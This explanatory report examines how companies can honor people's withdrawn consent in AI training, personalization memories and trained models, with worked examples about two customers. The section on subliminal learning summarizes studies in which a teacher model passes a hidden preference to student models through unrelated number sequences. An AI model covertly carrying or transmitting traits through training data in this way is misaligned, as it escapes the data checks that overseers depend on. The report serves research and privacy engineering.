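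These attacks reveal that a record was used, but not what it contains. That would still be a serious disclosure if the file covered HIV patients, but in Ana's case it would mainly be evidence that the company had ignored her refusal.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter removed the 23 to 38 percent of outputs that were in the wrong format, and that each student model trained on 10,000 of the rest. The students, which started as copies of the same base model, also developed a preference for owls.

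Later experiments show how much the effect depends on the setup. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With the best adapter size and the model's default instructions, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent. The effect disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters instead of a small adapter. It also mostly disappeared when the student's background instructions differed between training and testing.

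Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. Other models represent owls differently, so the numbers seldom affect them. There may be exceptions, since Vo and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary text passed a trait between models with different architectures.

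Vo and colleagues also tested whether a trait survives repeated distillation. They trained teacher models to prefer owls, then trained ten generations of students. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers the previous generation produced. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the default instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed the shift. The researchers chose two of the three starting teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so these rates do not describe a typical chain.

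None of these experiments tested personal data. A love of owls is a broad preference that the researchers added on purpose, and the base model already knew what an owl was. Blank and colleagues found that a trait did not pass when the base model could not be steered towards it, which suggests that an obscure fact such as "Ana works from home" would be unlikely to pass. A general attitude, such as impatience with people who complain repeatedly, seems more likely to.

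The experiments show that searching a training file for names and forbidden topics cannot prove that an earlier model's influence has ended. Inspecting the student model may help. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify an acquired trait from changes in the student's adapter, without access to its training data.

### PATE: labels from a noisy vote

A company can limit in advance what labels reveal about its private data. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for this called Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, or PATE. The company splits its private data into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on the label for a piece of non-sensitive data, the company adds random noise to the vote counts, and only the winning label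 goes to the student model. The company never releases the teachers or the counts.

Suppose 250 teacher models vote on whether a complaint from a public forum is angry. Laplace noise with a scale of 20 changes each vote count by an average of 20, up or down.

| | Angry | Not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 190 | 60 |
| Random noise | −14 | +9 |
| Noisy count | 176 | 69 |

The student learns only "angry". Ana's chats are all in one teacher's part, so removing them can change at most one vote. If *g* is the gap between the two counts and γ is 1 divided by the noise scale, here 0.05, the probability that the noise reverses the result is

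(2 + γ*g*) / (4e^(γ*g*))

With a gap of 130 votes, the noise reverses the result about 0.32 percent of the time. If Ana's teacher switched sides, the gap would shrink to 128 and that figure would rise to about 0.35 percent. In a close vote of 126 to 124, the noise reverses the result 47.5 percent of the time, and one switched vote would raise that to 50 percent. In both cases, nobody could tell from the label whether the company had used Ana's chats.

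Each vote weakens the privacy guarantee. The paper's theorem gives an ε of 0.1 per vote at this noise level, although its experiments section gives 0.05. Papernot and colleagues calculated the total more precisely, using a method that adds less to ε when the teachers largely agree. For handwritten digits, a student trained with 100 votes reached 98.0 percent accuracy with a total ε of 2.04, compared with 99.2 percent for a model trained directly on the private data. For photographs of house numbers, a student trained with 1,000 votes reached 90.7 percent with a total ε of 8.19, compared with 92.8 percent for direct training. An ε of 8.19 is a very weak guarantee because, even apart from the small allowance δ, it lets one record make a result about 3,600 times as likely.

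PATE works best when there are many private records and few possible answers. With 200,000 chats, each of the 250 teachers would train on only 800. That might be enough to recognize anger, but voting works poorly for writing support replies because the teachers would rarely produce the same wording. Like other uses of differential privacy, PATE can protect Marek's privacy, but using it doesn't honor Ana's refusal.

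### Synthetic data

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. Some methods produce records that are very close to their sources. One method, called SMOTE, picks a real record, finds a similar one and places a new record at a random point between them. If one customer has three complaints and a €40 bill, and another has five complaints and a €60 bill, a synthetic customer a quarter of the way between them has 3.5 complaints and a €45 bill.

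When SMOTE makes several synthetic records from the same pair of real records, they lie on a straight line, and two such lines can cross at a real person's record. *Neighborhood Watch* (Lautraite, Allard and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that used these crossings to reconstruct an average of 85 percent of the real records in eight datasets, with no false reconstructions. The attack relied on SMOTE using each real record several times.

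Lautraite and colleagues tested SMOTE and two related methods, Avatar and Simulant, which organizations have used to share health data as anonymous. For each real record, they ran the method 200 times to learn what kind of synthetic records it tended to produce. They then matched each released record to its most likely source. At a common privacy setting, they found the right source for 35 to 54 percent of SMOTE records, 10 to 29 percent of Avatar records and 2 to 5 percent of Simulant records, depending on the dataset. Random guessing would have succeeded less than 1 percent of the time.

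This was a demanding test because the attacker had the complete original dataset, which an outside researcher would not normally have but the hospital or company that made the synthetic data might. Avatar and SMOTE still leaked heavily in a separate membership test, where the attacker did not need to know which records the method had used.

The usual safety checks can miss such leaks. Many developers measure how close each synthetic record is to the nearest real one, and consider the dataset private if its records are no closer to the training data than other real records are. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older methods, and most passed. Attacks could still identify some people in the training data, and worked equally well whether or not a dataset passed. The main tests targeted unusual records, which are easier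 to identify, but in a further test with one method, about 20 percent of all training records were exposed to some extent.

A generator with differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on which attack someone tries. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) applies this approach to behavioral health data and adds a membership attack as a practical check. Random noise provides this guarantee only when it is part of a proven method. Simulant's developers argued that its random noise provided differential privacy, but Lautraite and colleagues dispute this.

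### When are synthetic data anonymous?

The GDPR has no special rule for synthetic data, so the general test for anonymity applies. *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an interview published in April 2026 by the European health-data project SYNTHIA, describes the legal status of synthetic data as unsettled. A synthetic customer record can still relate to the real customer it came from. A company that can match the two would find it hard to call the data anonymous in its own hands, even if an outsider could not match them.

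Regulators nevertheless encourage synthetic data. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB tells developers to consider synthetic data before collecting personal data, and the CNIL recommends it as an alternative to labeling sensitive data. This advice is about using less personal data, and does not mean regulators accept every synthetic dataset as anonymous. If the company had trained the generator on Ana's chat, it would not have honored her refusal, even if the resulting dataset were truly anonymous.

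### Should a restriction follow influence or identity?

There are two ways to decide where a restriction should end. Ana's refusal could cover everything her chat helped to make, which is how the intersection rule for policy tags works. Or it could cover only identifiable information and end when nobody can learn anything about her from the result, which is roughly the GDPR's position.

Both rules require the company to keep Ana's chat and its "angry customer" label out of the training file. The rules differ once the company has trained a classifier on the chat and label, assuming that nobody can extract anything about Ana from the classifier.

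If restrictions follow influence, the company cannot use the classifier, the label it gives Marek's chat or any model trained on that label. Ana's refusal would block the use of a label about Marek, even though removing her one chat from 200,000 would almost certainly leave that label unchanged. Refusals would also accumulate, as they do with policy tags.

If restrictions follow identifiable information, the company can use the classifier freely, but it then benefits from data it had no permission to use. Ana's setting also means less than it appeared to, because it offered her a choice about training, not about whether a model could identify her. This rule also applies to each person separately. If 40,000 of the 200,000 customers had refused, their chats could together change many labels even though no single chat would matter much, especially if the people who refused also complained most.

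The better rule depends on when the person objected. If someone refused before training, the restriction can reasonably cover anything their chat would influence, because the company can honor it by leaving the chat out, without measuring its effect. For Marek, who agreed at the time, restricting only identifiable information is more workable, because tracing every effect of his chats would undo work he had allowed.

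If the company has already ignored refusals, it could train a second classifier without any of the refusers' chats and use it to relabel the 100,000 chats. This would remove Ana's influence on Marek's label, even if no one could have measured that influence. But the company would still need to replace a support model trained on the old labels.

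## What happens to profiles and assistant memories when consent is withdrawn?

A company can usually erase the profile or assistant memory it keeps for one customer, because it stores each person's data separately. Erasing only what came from one chat is harder. On some major AI assistants, a memory can outlast the chat that produced it. Tests in 2026 also found that assistants' records often still reveal a fact after a user asks the assistant to forget it.

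### Four kinds of personalization state

Personalization state is whatever a service keeps in order to adapt to one user. Suppose Marek's broadband company also sells television, and he uses a separate AI assistant for everyday questions. The two services might keep the following about him:

| State | How the service computes it | What erasing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ad segment | A rule or classifier uses his recent activity to put him in a category, such as "interested in fitness" | Remove the category and stop the rule from assigning it again |
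| User vector | Software finds the list of numbers that best predicts his choices | Delete the vector and the viewing history behind it |
| Memories and chat summaries | A language model writes notes about him from his chats | Delete each note, its embedding and any summary that repeats it |
| Personal adapter | Training on his chats adjusts a small add-on while the main model stays fixed | Delete the adapter, or retrain it if he withdraws only some chats |

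If Marek withdraws consent to all personalization, each service can look up his account and delete his profile and assistant memories without changing anyone else's service. Removing his data from shared model weights is much harder because they combine many people's data. A personal adapter, by contrast, takes fairly little compute to retrain. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, a common type of adapter needs about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the table itself.

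### What remains in a recommender

Many recommenders give each user and each program a vector, and multiply the two to predict a rating. The program vectors are shared, and the company computes them from everyone's ratings. If each vector is a single number, the number for a program is

*v* = (Σ *u*ᵢ*r*ᵢ) / (λ + Σ *u*ᵢ²)

Here *u*ᵢ is a viewer's number, *r*ᵢ is that viewer's rating, and λ is a constant that keeps the result from growing too large.

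Suppose three people rated a documentary about heart operations. Two of them have the number 1 and gave it a 3, while Marek has the number 2 and gave it a 5. If λ is 1, the documentary's number is 16/7, or about 2.29. Without Marek's rating, it would be 6/3, or 2. If the company deletes Marek's number but keeps the 2.29, his rating still affects what it recommends to other people. His rating would make much less difference if the documentary had thousands of ratings.

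The parts of a system that users share can also expose individuals. In *"You Might Also Like"* (2011), Calandrino and colleagues tracked changes in websites' public lists of related items. When they already knew some of a customer's choices, they could sometimes infer others from those changes.

Retraining the recommender from scratch without Marek's ratings would remove his influence. Chen, Sun and colleagues proposed a faster method, RecEraser, in *Recommendation Unlearning* (2022). It divides the ratings into groups, trains a separate model on each, and learns how to combine the models' predictions. After a deletion, the company retrains only the affected model and the combining step. With ten equal groups, deleting one rating requires retraining on about a tenth of the data. This advantage disappears when many people withdraw at once, because 50 deletions spread at random would affect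 all ten groups about 95 percent of the time.

### Three rules for one deleted chat

Suppose Marek's assistant has stored the memory "recovering from heart surgery", which it inferred from three chats. In the first, he asked which exercises are safe six weeks after a bypass operation. In the second, he asked when he could drive again after surgery, and in the third, he looked for a cardiac rehabilitation class. The first chat alone supports the inference. The second and third support it only together, since people also attend such classes after a heart attack that needed no surgery.

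Marek now deletes the first chat. The assistant could delete everything that depended on that chat, recompute its memories from the remaining chats, or keep a memory as long as at least one of its source chats remains.

| Marek deletes | Delete dependents | Recompute | Keep while any source is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chat | Memory goes | Memory probably returns | Memory stays |
| First and second chats | Memory goes | Becomes something like "attends a heart class" | Memory stays, without enough support |
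| All three chats | Memory goes | Memory goes | Memory goes |

Recomputing is a sensible default if Marek was only tidying his chat history, since he may still want exercise advice that accounts for his operation. The third rule is the worst because it can preserve a claim that the remaining chats don't support.

If Marek wants the assistant to forget his heart surgery, recomputing the memory from his two remaining chats also fails. The memory is health data, and if the company relies on his explicit consent to store it, it loses that basis when he withdraws consent, even if the chats still imply the surgery. The company should then delete the memory and stop the assistant from inferring it again. A general block on health memories would be safer than a note reading "do not infer heart surgery", which would itself reveal the surgery.

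### Delete and re-derive

Databases that store facts computed from other facts have long had the same problem. Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian described a solution in *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (1993). The database first deletes every fact that depended on the deleted data, directly or through other facts. It then restores any it can still derive from what remains.

Suppose the assistant had also used its memory of the surgery to save a low-salt meal plan. Deleting the first chat would lead to these steps:

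```
delete     first chat
delete     "recovering from heart surgery"    used the first chat
delete     low-salt meal plan                 used the memory
restore    "recovering from heart surgery"    second and third chats
restore    low-salt meal plan                 memory is back
```

The result is the same as recomputing everything, but the database leaves unaffected facts alone.

The same paper describes a simpler method that avoids deleting facts only to restore them. It counts the ways the database can derive each fact and deletes the fact when the count reaches zero. Counting can fail when facts support each other in a loop, which an assistant can easily create. It might tell Marek, "Since you're recovering from heart surgery, take the lift," and later use a summary of that conversation as further evidence of the surgery. If Marek deleted his three original chats, the memory and the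 summary would still support each other, so neither count would reach zero. Deleting both first breaks the loop because no remaining data can restore them.

The method needs a record of each fact's sources and a repeatable rule for deriving it. A free-text summary such as "Marek cooks for two, works nights and is recovering from heart surgery" has neither. It doesn't show which chats the statement about heart surgery came from, and a language model may produce a different summary if it is run again on the same chats.

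*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that removing only the messages that match a request is not enough, because later messages depend on earlier ones. Its system, DellM, keeps a graph of these dependencies to determine what else to delete.

### The cost of recording every source

The safest way to record a summary's sources is to list everything the language model read when writing it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, used ten long conversations from a research dataset to measure how many memories this method erases when messages are forgotten. When a model summarized whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory depended on an average of 181.5 messages, and forgetting a random 1 percent of messages erased 73.0 percent of the memories. When the model instead extracted facts from four messages at a time, the same deletions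 erased only 3.8 percent. As with policy tags, the effect grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Re-deriving the lost memories repaired most of the damage. With session summaries, the model's score on questions it should still have been able to answer fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after 19 minutes of re-deriving memories. The version that read four messages at a time started at 31.8 and fell only to 30.7 before any memories were re-derived. An assistant that takes notes from short passages may therefore be both easier to correct and more useful, at least with the fairly small models tested.

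A less cautious rule, which recorded only the three most similar passages as sources, erased fewer memories but left the topics of 13 of 71 planted secrets readable when the model wrote session summaries.

Ameur and colleagues built a system called Linera, which encrypts each memory with a key derived from its sources' keys. Destroying the key to one message makes everything derived from that message unreadable, even in backups. An attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of the 71 secrets after ordinary deletion and none after deletion with Linera. Linera doesn't protect a secret that also appears in a message the user hasn't deleted.

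### When other messages reveal the same fact

That limitation matters because people leave clues in many places. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) put 456 invented secrets into long fictional conversations. For each secret, they also wrote other messages that revealed it only when combined. On average, about 16 different combinations were each enough to reveal the secret.

The researchers then deleted the message that stated each secret and everything derived from it. The assistants' own searches turned up the secrets less often, so some of them seemed to be gone. But when the researchers gave the same models the remaining relevant records directly, the models recovered 85 to 99 percent of the secrets. Deleting ten more messages chosen by a language model still left 39 to 76 percent recoverable.

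To remove a secret from memory, a system has to delete at least one chat from every combination that reveals it. For Marek's surgery, that means deleting the first chat and either the second or the third. In Zhang and colleagues' conversations, deleting three well-chosen messages was enough on average, but the search for messages to delete found only about half of the relevant ones. Many clues shared few words with the user's request. The researchers planted these clues, so the results do not show how often real chats contain them.

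*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests to forget, including some about facts the user had never stated but the assistant could infer. No system fully handled more than 1.5 percent of the requests, and most handled none. The test was strict: it checked whether a system kept unrelated memories and resisted attempts to extract the forgotten fact. The systems either left the information easy to extract or deleted far more than the user had asked.

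### What the companies say about deleted chats

The four largest American providers of AI assistants publish instructions for deleting memories. The table summarizes OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and help pages from Meta. Most are dated August to November 2026, but Google's instructions on connected apps and Meta's on deleting details are from March.

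| Company | After the user deletes a chat | To remove a remembered detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A saved memory made from it may remain | Delete the memory, the original chat and any other source |
| Google | Gemini stops using information from that chat to personalize replies, but saved instructions remain | Delete every chat that contains the detail, and disconnect any app that has it |
| Anthropic | Memory entries made from it remain | Delete the entry in settings |
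| Meta | The instructions for deleting chats do not mention saved details | Delete the detail, though Meta AI may still mention it if it came up in a recent chat |

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, the memory "recovering from heart surgery" could remain even after Marek deleted all three chats. These policies are looser than any of the three rules above. Google's policy comes closest to recomputing. Keeping a memory is not necessarily wrong, since some users want to clear their chat history without losing their preferences, but the companies leave it to users to find and delete both the chats and the memories.

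Finding all the data to delete may be difficult. OpenAI warns that its memory summary can leave things out and that the sources listed under a reply may be incomplete. Its "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a detail without deleting the source. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If human reviewers have seen a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that assistants' public documentation reveals little about where derived memories came from or how deletion spreads.

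Anthropic changed Claude's memory system on 25 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). The old version, which some enterprise customers still have, updates a single summary within 24 hours and removes information that came from deleted chats. The new version stores separate topics that users can read, edit and delete. Users can inspect these memories more easily, but deleting a chat no longer deletes the memories drawn from it.

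The new version does not save health information by default. Marek would have to turn on a setting for sensitive topics before the assistant could remember his surgery. If he later turned it off, Anthropic would remove the sensitive memories already saved. This handles withdrawn consent much better than making him search for the right chats, because the setting applies to a whole category of inferences, whatever their source.

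### The two Meta rulings

Meta says Meta AI can share remembered details between a user's linked accounts. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on how far Meta may combine people's data for personalization, though both cases were about Facebook.

*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) arose after Germany's competition authority prohibited Meta from combining Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps without users' consent. The Court held that Meta could not justify personalized advertising as necessary for its contract with users unless the service could not work without it. It also could not rely on its legitimate interests to personalize advertising without consent. Users had to be free to refuse particular uses of their data without giving up Facebook, and Meta could charge an appropriate fee, if necessary, for an equivalent version without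 those uses. The Court also said it was appropriate for users to be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook.

A company can more easily honor separate consent for each data source if it keeps the sources apart. If a platform computes one vector from a user's activity on and off its site, and the user withdraws consent for the off-site data, it must recompute the vector from the on-site data. If it keeps a separate vector for each source, it can delete the off-site one.

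*Schrems v Meta* (2024) limits personalization even for people who never withdraw consent. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had received ads aimed at gay men, though he had not stated his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile. The Court held that data minimization prevents a platform from targeting ads with all the personal data it has gathered, without any time limit or distinction between types of data. It did not set a maximum period, but a company that lets its ad segments expire would be in a stronger position than one that keeps them indefinitely.

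Schrems mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to personalize advertising using other data about his orientation obtained from outside apps and websites. By the same reasoning, if Marek spoke publicly about his operation, an advertising platform could not treat that as permission to use data about his visits to heart clinics' websites.

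## Can a trained model be made to honor a withdrawal?

A company can honor a withdrawal by retraining the model from scratch without the person's data. This is very expensive for a large model, and no cheaper method gives the same guarantee for a language model trained in the usual way. In tests published in 2026, several methods stopped models from revealing private details in response to direct questions, but the details often came back after a little more training.

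### Why there is no row to delete

When Marek withdraws his consent, the company can delete his row from the training file, but the model has no "row 42" to delete, as Kolpakov puts it in *The AI right to unlearn*. During training, software takes a small batch of chats and slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the model predicts those chats better. It then repeats this with the next batch, starting from the new parameters.

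*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains why a developer can't simply subtract the effect of Marek's chat from a trained model. Every later update depends on the one his chat caused. The batches also come in random order, so two training runs on identical data produce different models. For a complex model, there is no efficient way to measure how one example changed the parameters.

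Training is random, so the same data can produce different models, and unlearning is defined by how likely each one is. A method is called exact if training on Marek's chat and then unlearning it gives every possible model the same probability as training without the chat. Retraining from scratch is exact because the new run never uses his chat.

Even so, retraining removes only the influence of the data the company leaves out, and *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) notes that similar information may remain elsewhere in the training data. If Marek's neighbor complained about the same faults and mentioned him by name, the retrained model could still learn something about him. The company also has to start from the original base model, because training the current one further would build on parameters that his chats helped to set. Labels from a classifier trained on his chats would also bring back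 some of their influence.

### SISA: retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a form of exact unlearning that takes less computation. Like RecEraser, the later method for recommenders, it splits the data into *S* separate parts, called shards, and trains a model on each, so Marek's withdrawal affects only one model. The models never exchange information during training, and they vote on each answer.

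If *k* withdrawals fall at random and the company handles them together, the average share of shards it must retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ

| Withdrawals | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard, or about 60 requests for the 20 shards here. The savings could disappear quickly, since 100 requests would come from just one in 2,000 of the 200,000 customers. With 200 shards, 100 withdrawals would affect only about 39 percent of the shards, but each model would train on just 1,000 chats.

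The company should also keep each customer's chats in a single shard. If it scattered ten of Marek's chats at random across 20 shards, his withdrawal alone would affect about eight of the shards.

Slicing saves more time. The company adds each shard's data in stages and saves a copy of the model before each stage. If Marek's chat came in at the last stage, the company can go back to the copy saved just before that stage. It must then delete any later copies, since his chat influenced those too.

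With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, handling 39 deletions was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to train that model.

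SISA would suit the classifier that labels customers angry. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) also applies SISA to classifiers. The method is much harder to use for a model that writes replies, because voting works as poorly there as it does in PATE. A company also has to choose SISA before training, so it doesn't help with a model the company has already built.

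### Certified removal

Certified removal changes the existing model and comes with a proof that the result is close to retraining. The usual definition resembles differential privacy. For any set *T* of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ *T*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model ∈ *T*] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

One such method, by Guo and colleagues, calculates a single correction to the parameters. This leaves a small trace of the deleted data, which random noise hides. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that the method works for simple models such as linear regression. More complex models need a first stage trained either on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover, or with differential privacy. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that certified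 methods also typically need more than the withdrawn data, such as access to the remaining data or control over the original training.

Ana's company might therefore use certified removal for a simple formula that predicts cancellations from payment history, but it could not apply the method directly to its support chatbot.

### Approximate unlearning

For language models, researchers mostly use approximate methods, which come with no such proof. The simplest, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten, which makes the model worse at predicting them. Too many reverse steps ruin the model. Many methods therefore also train on a sample of the data the company is keeping, or limit how far the model can move from its earlier behavior.

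Developers usually train language models in stages, such as general instructions first and safety later, and the order affects the result. Yu and colleagues found that this creates a basic problem for methods that use only the data to be forgotten. In a simplified mathematical setting, they proved that two models trained on the same data in opposite orders keep moving apart during gradient ascent. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to a given retrained model.

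An unlearning method that ignores the order of training can't be directed at the right target, even if each model should have its own because the company would retrain in the original order. Yu and colleagues also tested language models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, training each on the same four datasets in four different orders. The same unlearning procedure gave clearly different results depending on the order. The data used last in training was generally the slowest to unlearn. If the company trained on Marek's chats last month, they may be harder to remove than chats from an earlier stage.

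### Do forgotten details come back?

The most informative tests include a model that was never trained on the private data. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on news articles and on emails from the energy company Enron, then tried 19 methods of removing personal details in the emails from the model. They also trained a comparison model on the news articles alone.

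The table shows how often each model revealed a detail when asked directly, when the prompt included some examples, and after brief fine-tuning on 50 examples. The last column is a score for answering questions about the news.

| Model | Asked directly | With examples | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
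| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

All four methods looked successful when judged only by direct questions. After fine-tuning, the models treated with three of them leaked almost as much as the original model, or more. RMU, which changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers, came close to the retrained model, but the treated model lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news.

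A comparison is necessary because the retrained model reached 13.1 percent without having trained on the emails. Some details may be easy to guess, such as a work email address that follows a pattern. The retrained model and NPO both went through the 50 fine-tuning examples three times, while gradient ascent and RMU went through them ten times, so the fairest comparison is between the retrained model's 13.1 percent and NPO's 56.8 percent. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) recommends this kind of test, with equal training for both models, because almost any model can relearn a fact with enough training.

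For the results above, Chen and colleagues applied the unlearning methods to only a fifth of the private records. Gradient ascent reduced direct leaks of the other four fifths just as much, and fine-tuning brought those details back just as often. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to avoid a type of answer, and that unlearning Marek's details could change its answers about other customers.

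An outsider would need a copy of the model, or a service that allows fine-tuning, to recover details this way. But the company may well fine-tune the model again for its own reasons. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes an earlier study in which training on a small, unrelated dataset was enough to bring back harmful knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten.

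Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested how much unlearned information can be recovered from a model without further training. They made a model memorize the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97 percent of those postcodes. This was the worst result, and it came from a model deliberately trained to memorize, but Hu and colleagues think a better audit would recover even more.

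Unlearning may also remove a name from a model without removing the information about the subject. In *ShadowBench* (2026), the unlearning method NPO cut one model's score on direct questions from 0.311 to 0.112, but the model still answered 64.9 percent of the indirect questions correctly, down from 100 percent. A second model did worse on the indirect questions, but unlearning had badly damaged its general performance.

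Compression can undo unlearning too. Companies often round a model's parameters to make it cheaper to run, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains that rounding can erase small changes. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54 and the software rounds to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.5 either way. Earlier work recovered factual knowledge by rounding, but Hu and colleagues found that it restored little of the private information in their tests. Newer methods, including those in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), reduce the problem.

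A better method may exist, but *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that how methods rank on privacy depends on the data, the model and the attack. A company therefore can't assume that the method that wins a published test will work on its own chatbot.

### Limiting everyone's influence in advance

Before anyone withdraws, a company can also limit how much any record affects the model. When it was released, Google's VaultGemma, with one billion parameters, was the largest openly available language model trained this way from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes capping how far any one piece of text can move the parameters at each training step, then adding random noise.

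The resulting model is differentially private, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. Apart from the small allowance δ, including one piece of text in training can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. When the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models all reproduced some. The test detects only exact or near copies, so it would miss a fact that the model had learned and put in other words.

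However, the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The software splits long documents across several sequences, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, with each repeat counted separately. Under the standard rule for groups, ε grows in proportion to the number of sequences. If Marek's details appeared in three sequences, ε would be 6 and the limit would rise from 7.4 to about 400. With seven, the limit would be about 1.2 million, so high that it would guarantee almost nothing.

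Ana's company could do better because it knows which chats belong to which customer. It could cap and hide each customer's total influence during fine-tuning. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) cites research on this approach from 2024 or earlier. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues warn that private fine-tuning does nothing about what the base model has already memorized, but Marek's support chats were never in the base model's training data.

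This privacy protection makes a model less useful. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on a trivia test, compared with 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and its developers estimate that it is about as useful as models trained without such protection were about five years earlier.

Differential privacy also doesn't remove anyone's data from a model. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that each record keeps some influence unless ε is zero, and a model with an ε of zero could learn nothing from its data. For Marek, who agreed to the training, a small, proven limit on his data's influence may be a reasonable substitute for removal, and it would help the company show that the model is anonymous. Google DeepMind advertises on its *VaultGemma* product page that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance". That is fair as a claim about preventing leaks, but not about honoring a refusal like Ana's.

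### How could anyone check?

Suppose the company tells Marek that it has removed the influence of his data from its model. He can't inspect the parameters, and an auditor who can may not learn much from them.

*Unlearning Imperative* (2025) notes that membership inference, the attack that tests whether a record was in the training data, is also a common check on unlearning because it doesn't require retraining. Chen and colleagues tried a popular version called Min-K on their Enron model. It scored 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the test failed to detect the emails even when the model had certainly trained on them, its failure to detect them later isn't evidence that the model unlearned them. This was one test on one dataset, and others may do better. But before using a test to check unlearning, an auditor should confirm that it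 can detect the data in the original model.

Developers can also add random made-up records, called canaries, to the data before training. If the developer later unlearns some of the canaries and an auditor can still extract them, the unlearning method doesn't work. Grasshoff and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the design of the canaries and the prompts. Only someone who controls the training can add canaries, and the test measures how much a model leaks in general, not whether it has kept anything about Marek.

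When a person makes a request, the CNIL recommends that developers of generative models question the model about that person, using prompts the person suggests if necessary. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model memorized the data, because the model might have guessed it or the assistant might have looked it up in a connected database, such as the company's search index. Retraining the model would not remove an address stored there. If the company can't rule out that the model memorized the person's data, the CNIL recommends telling the person so.

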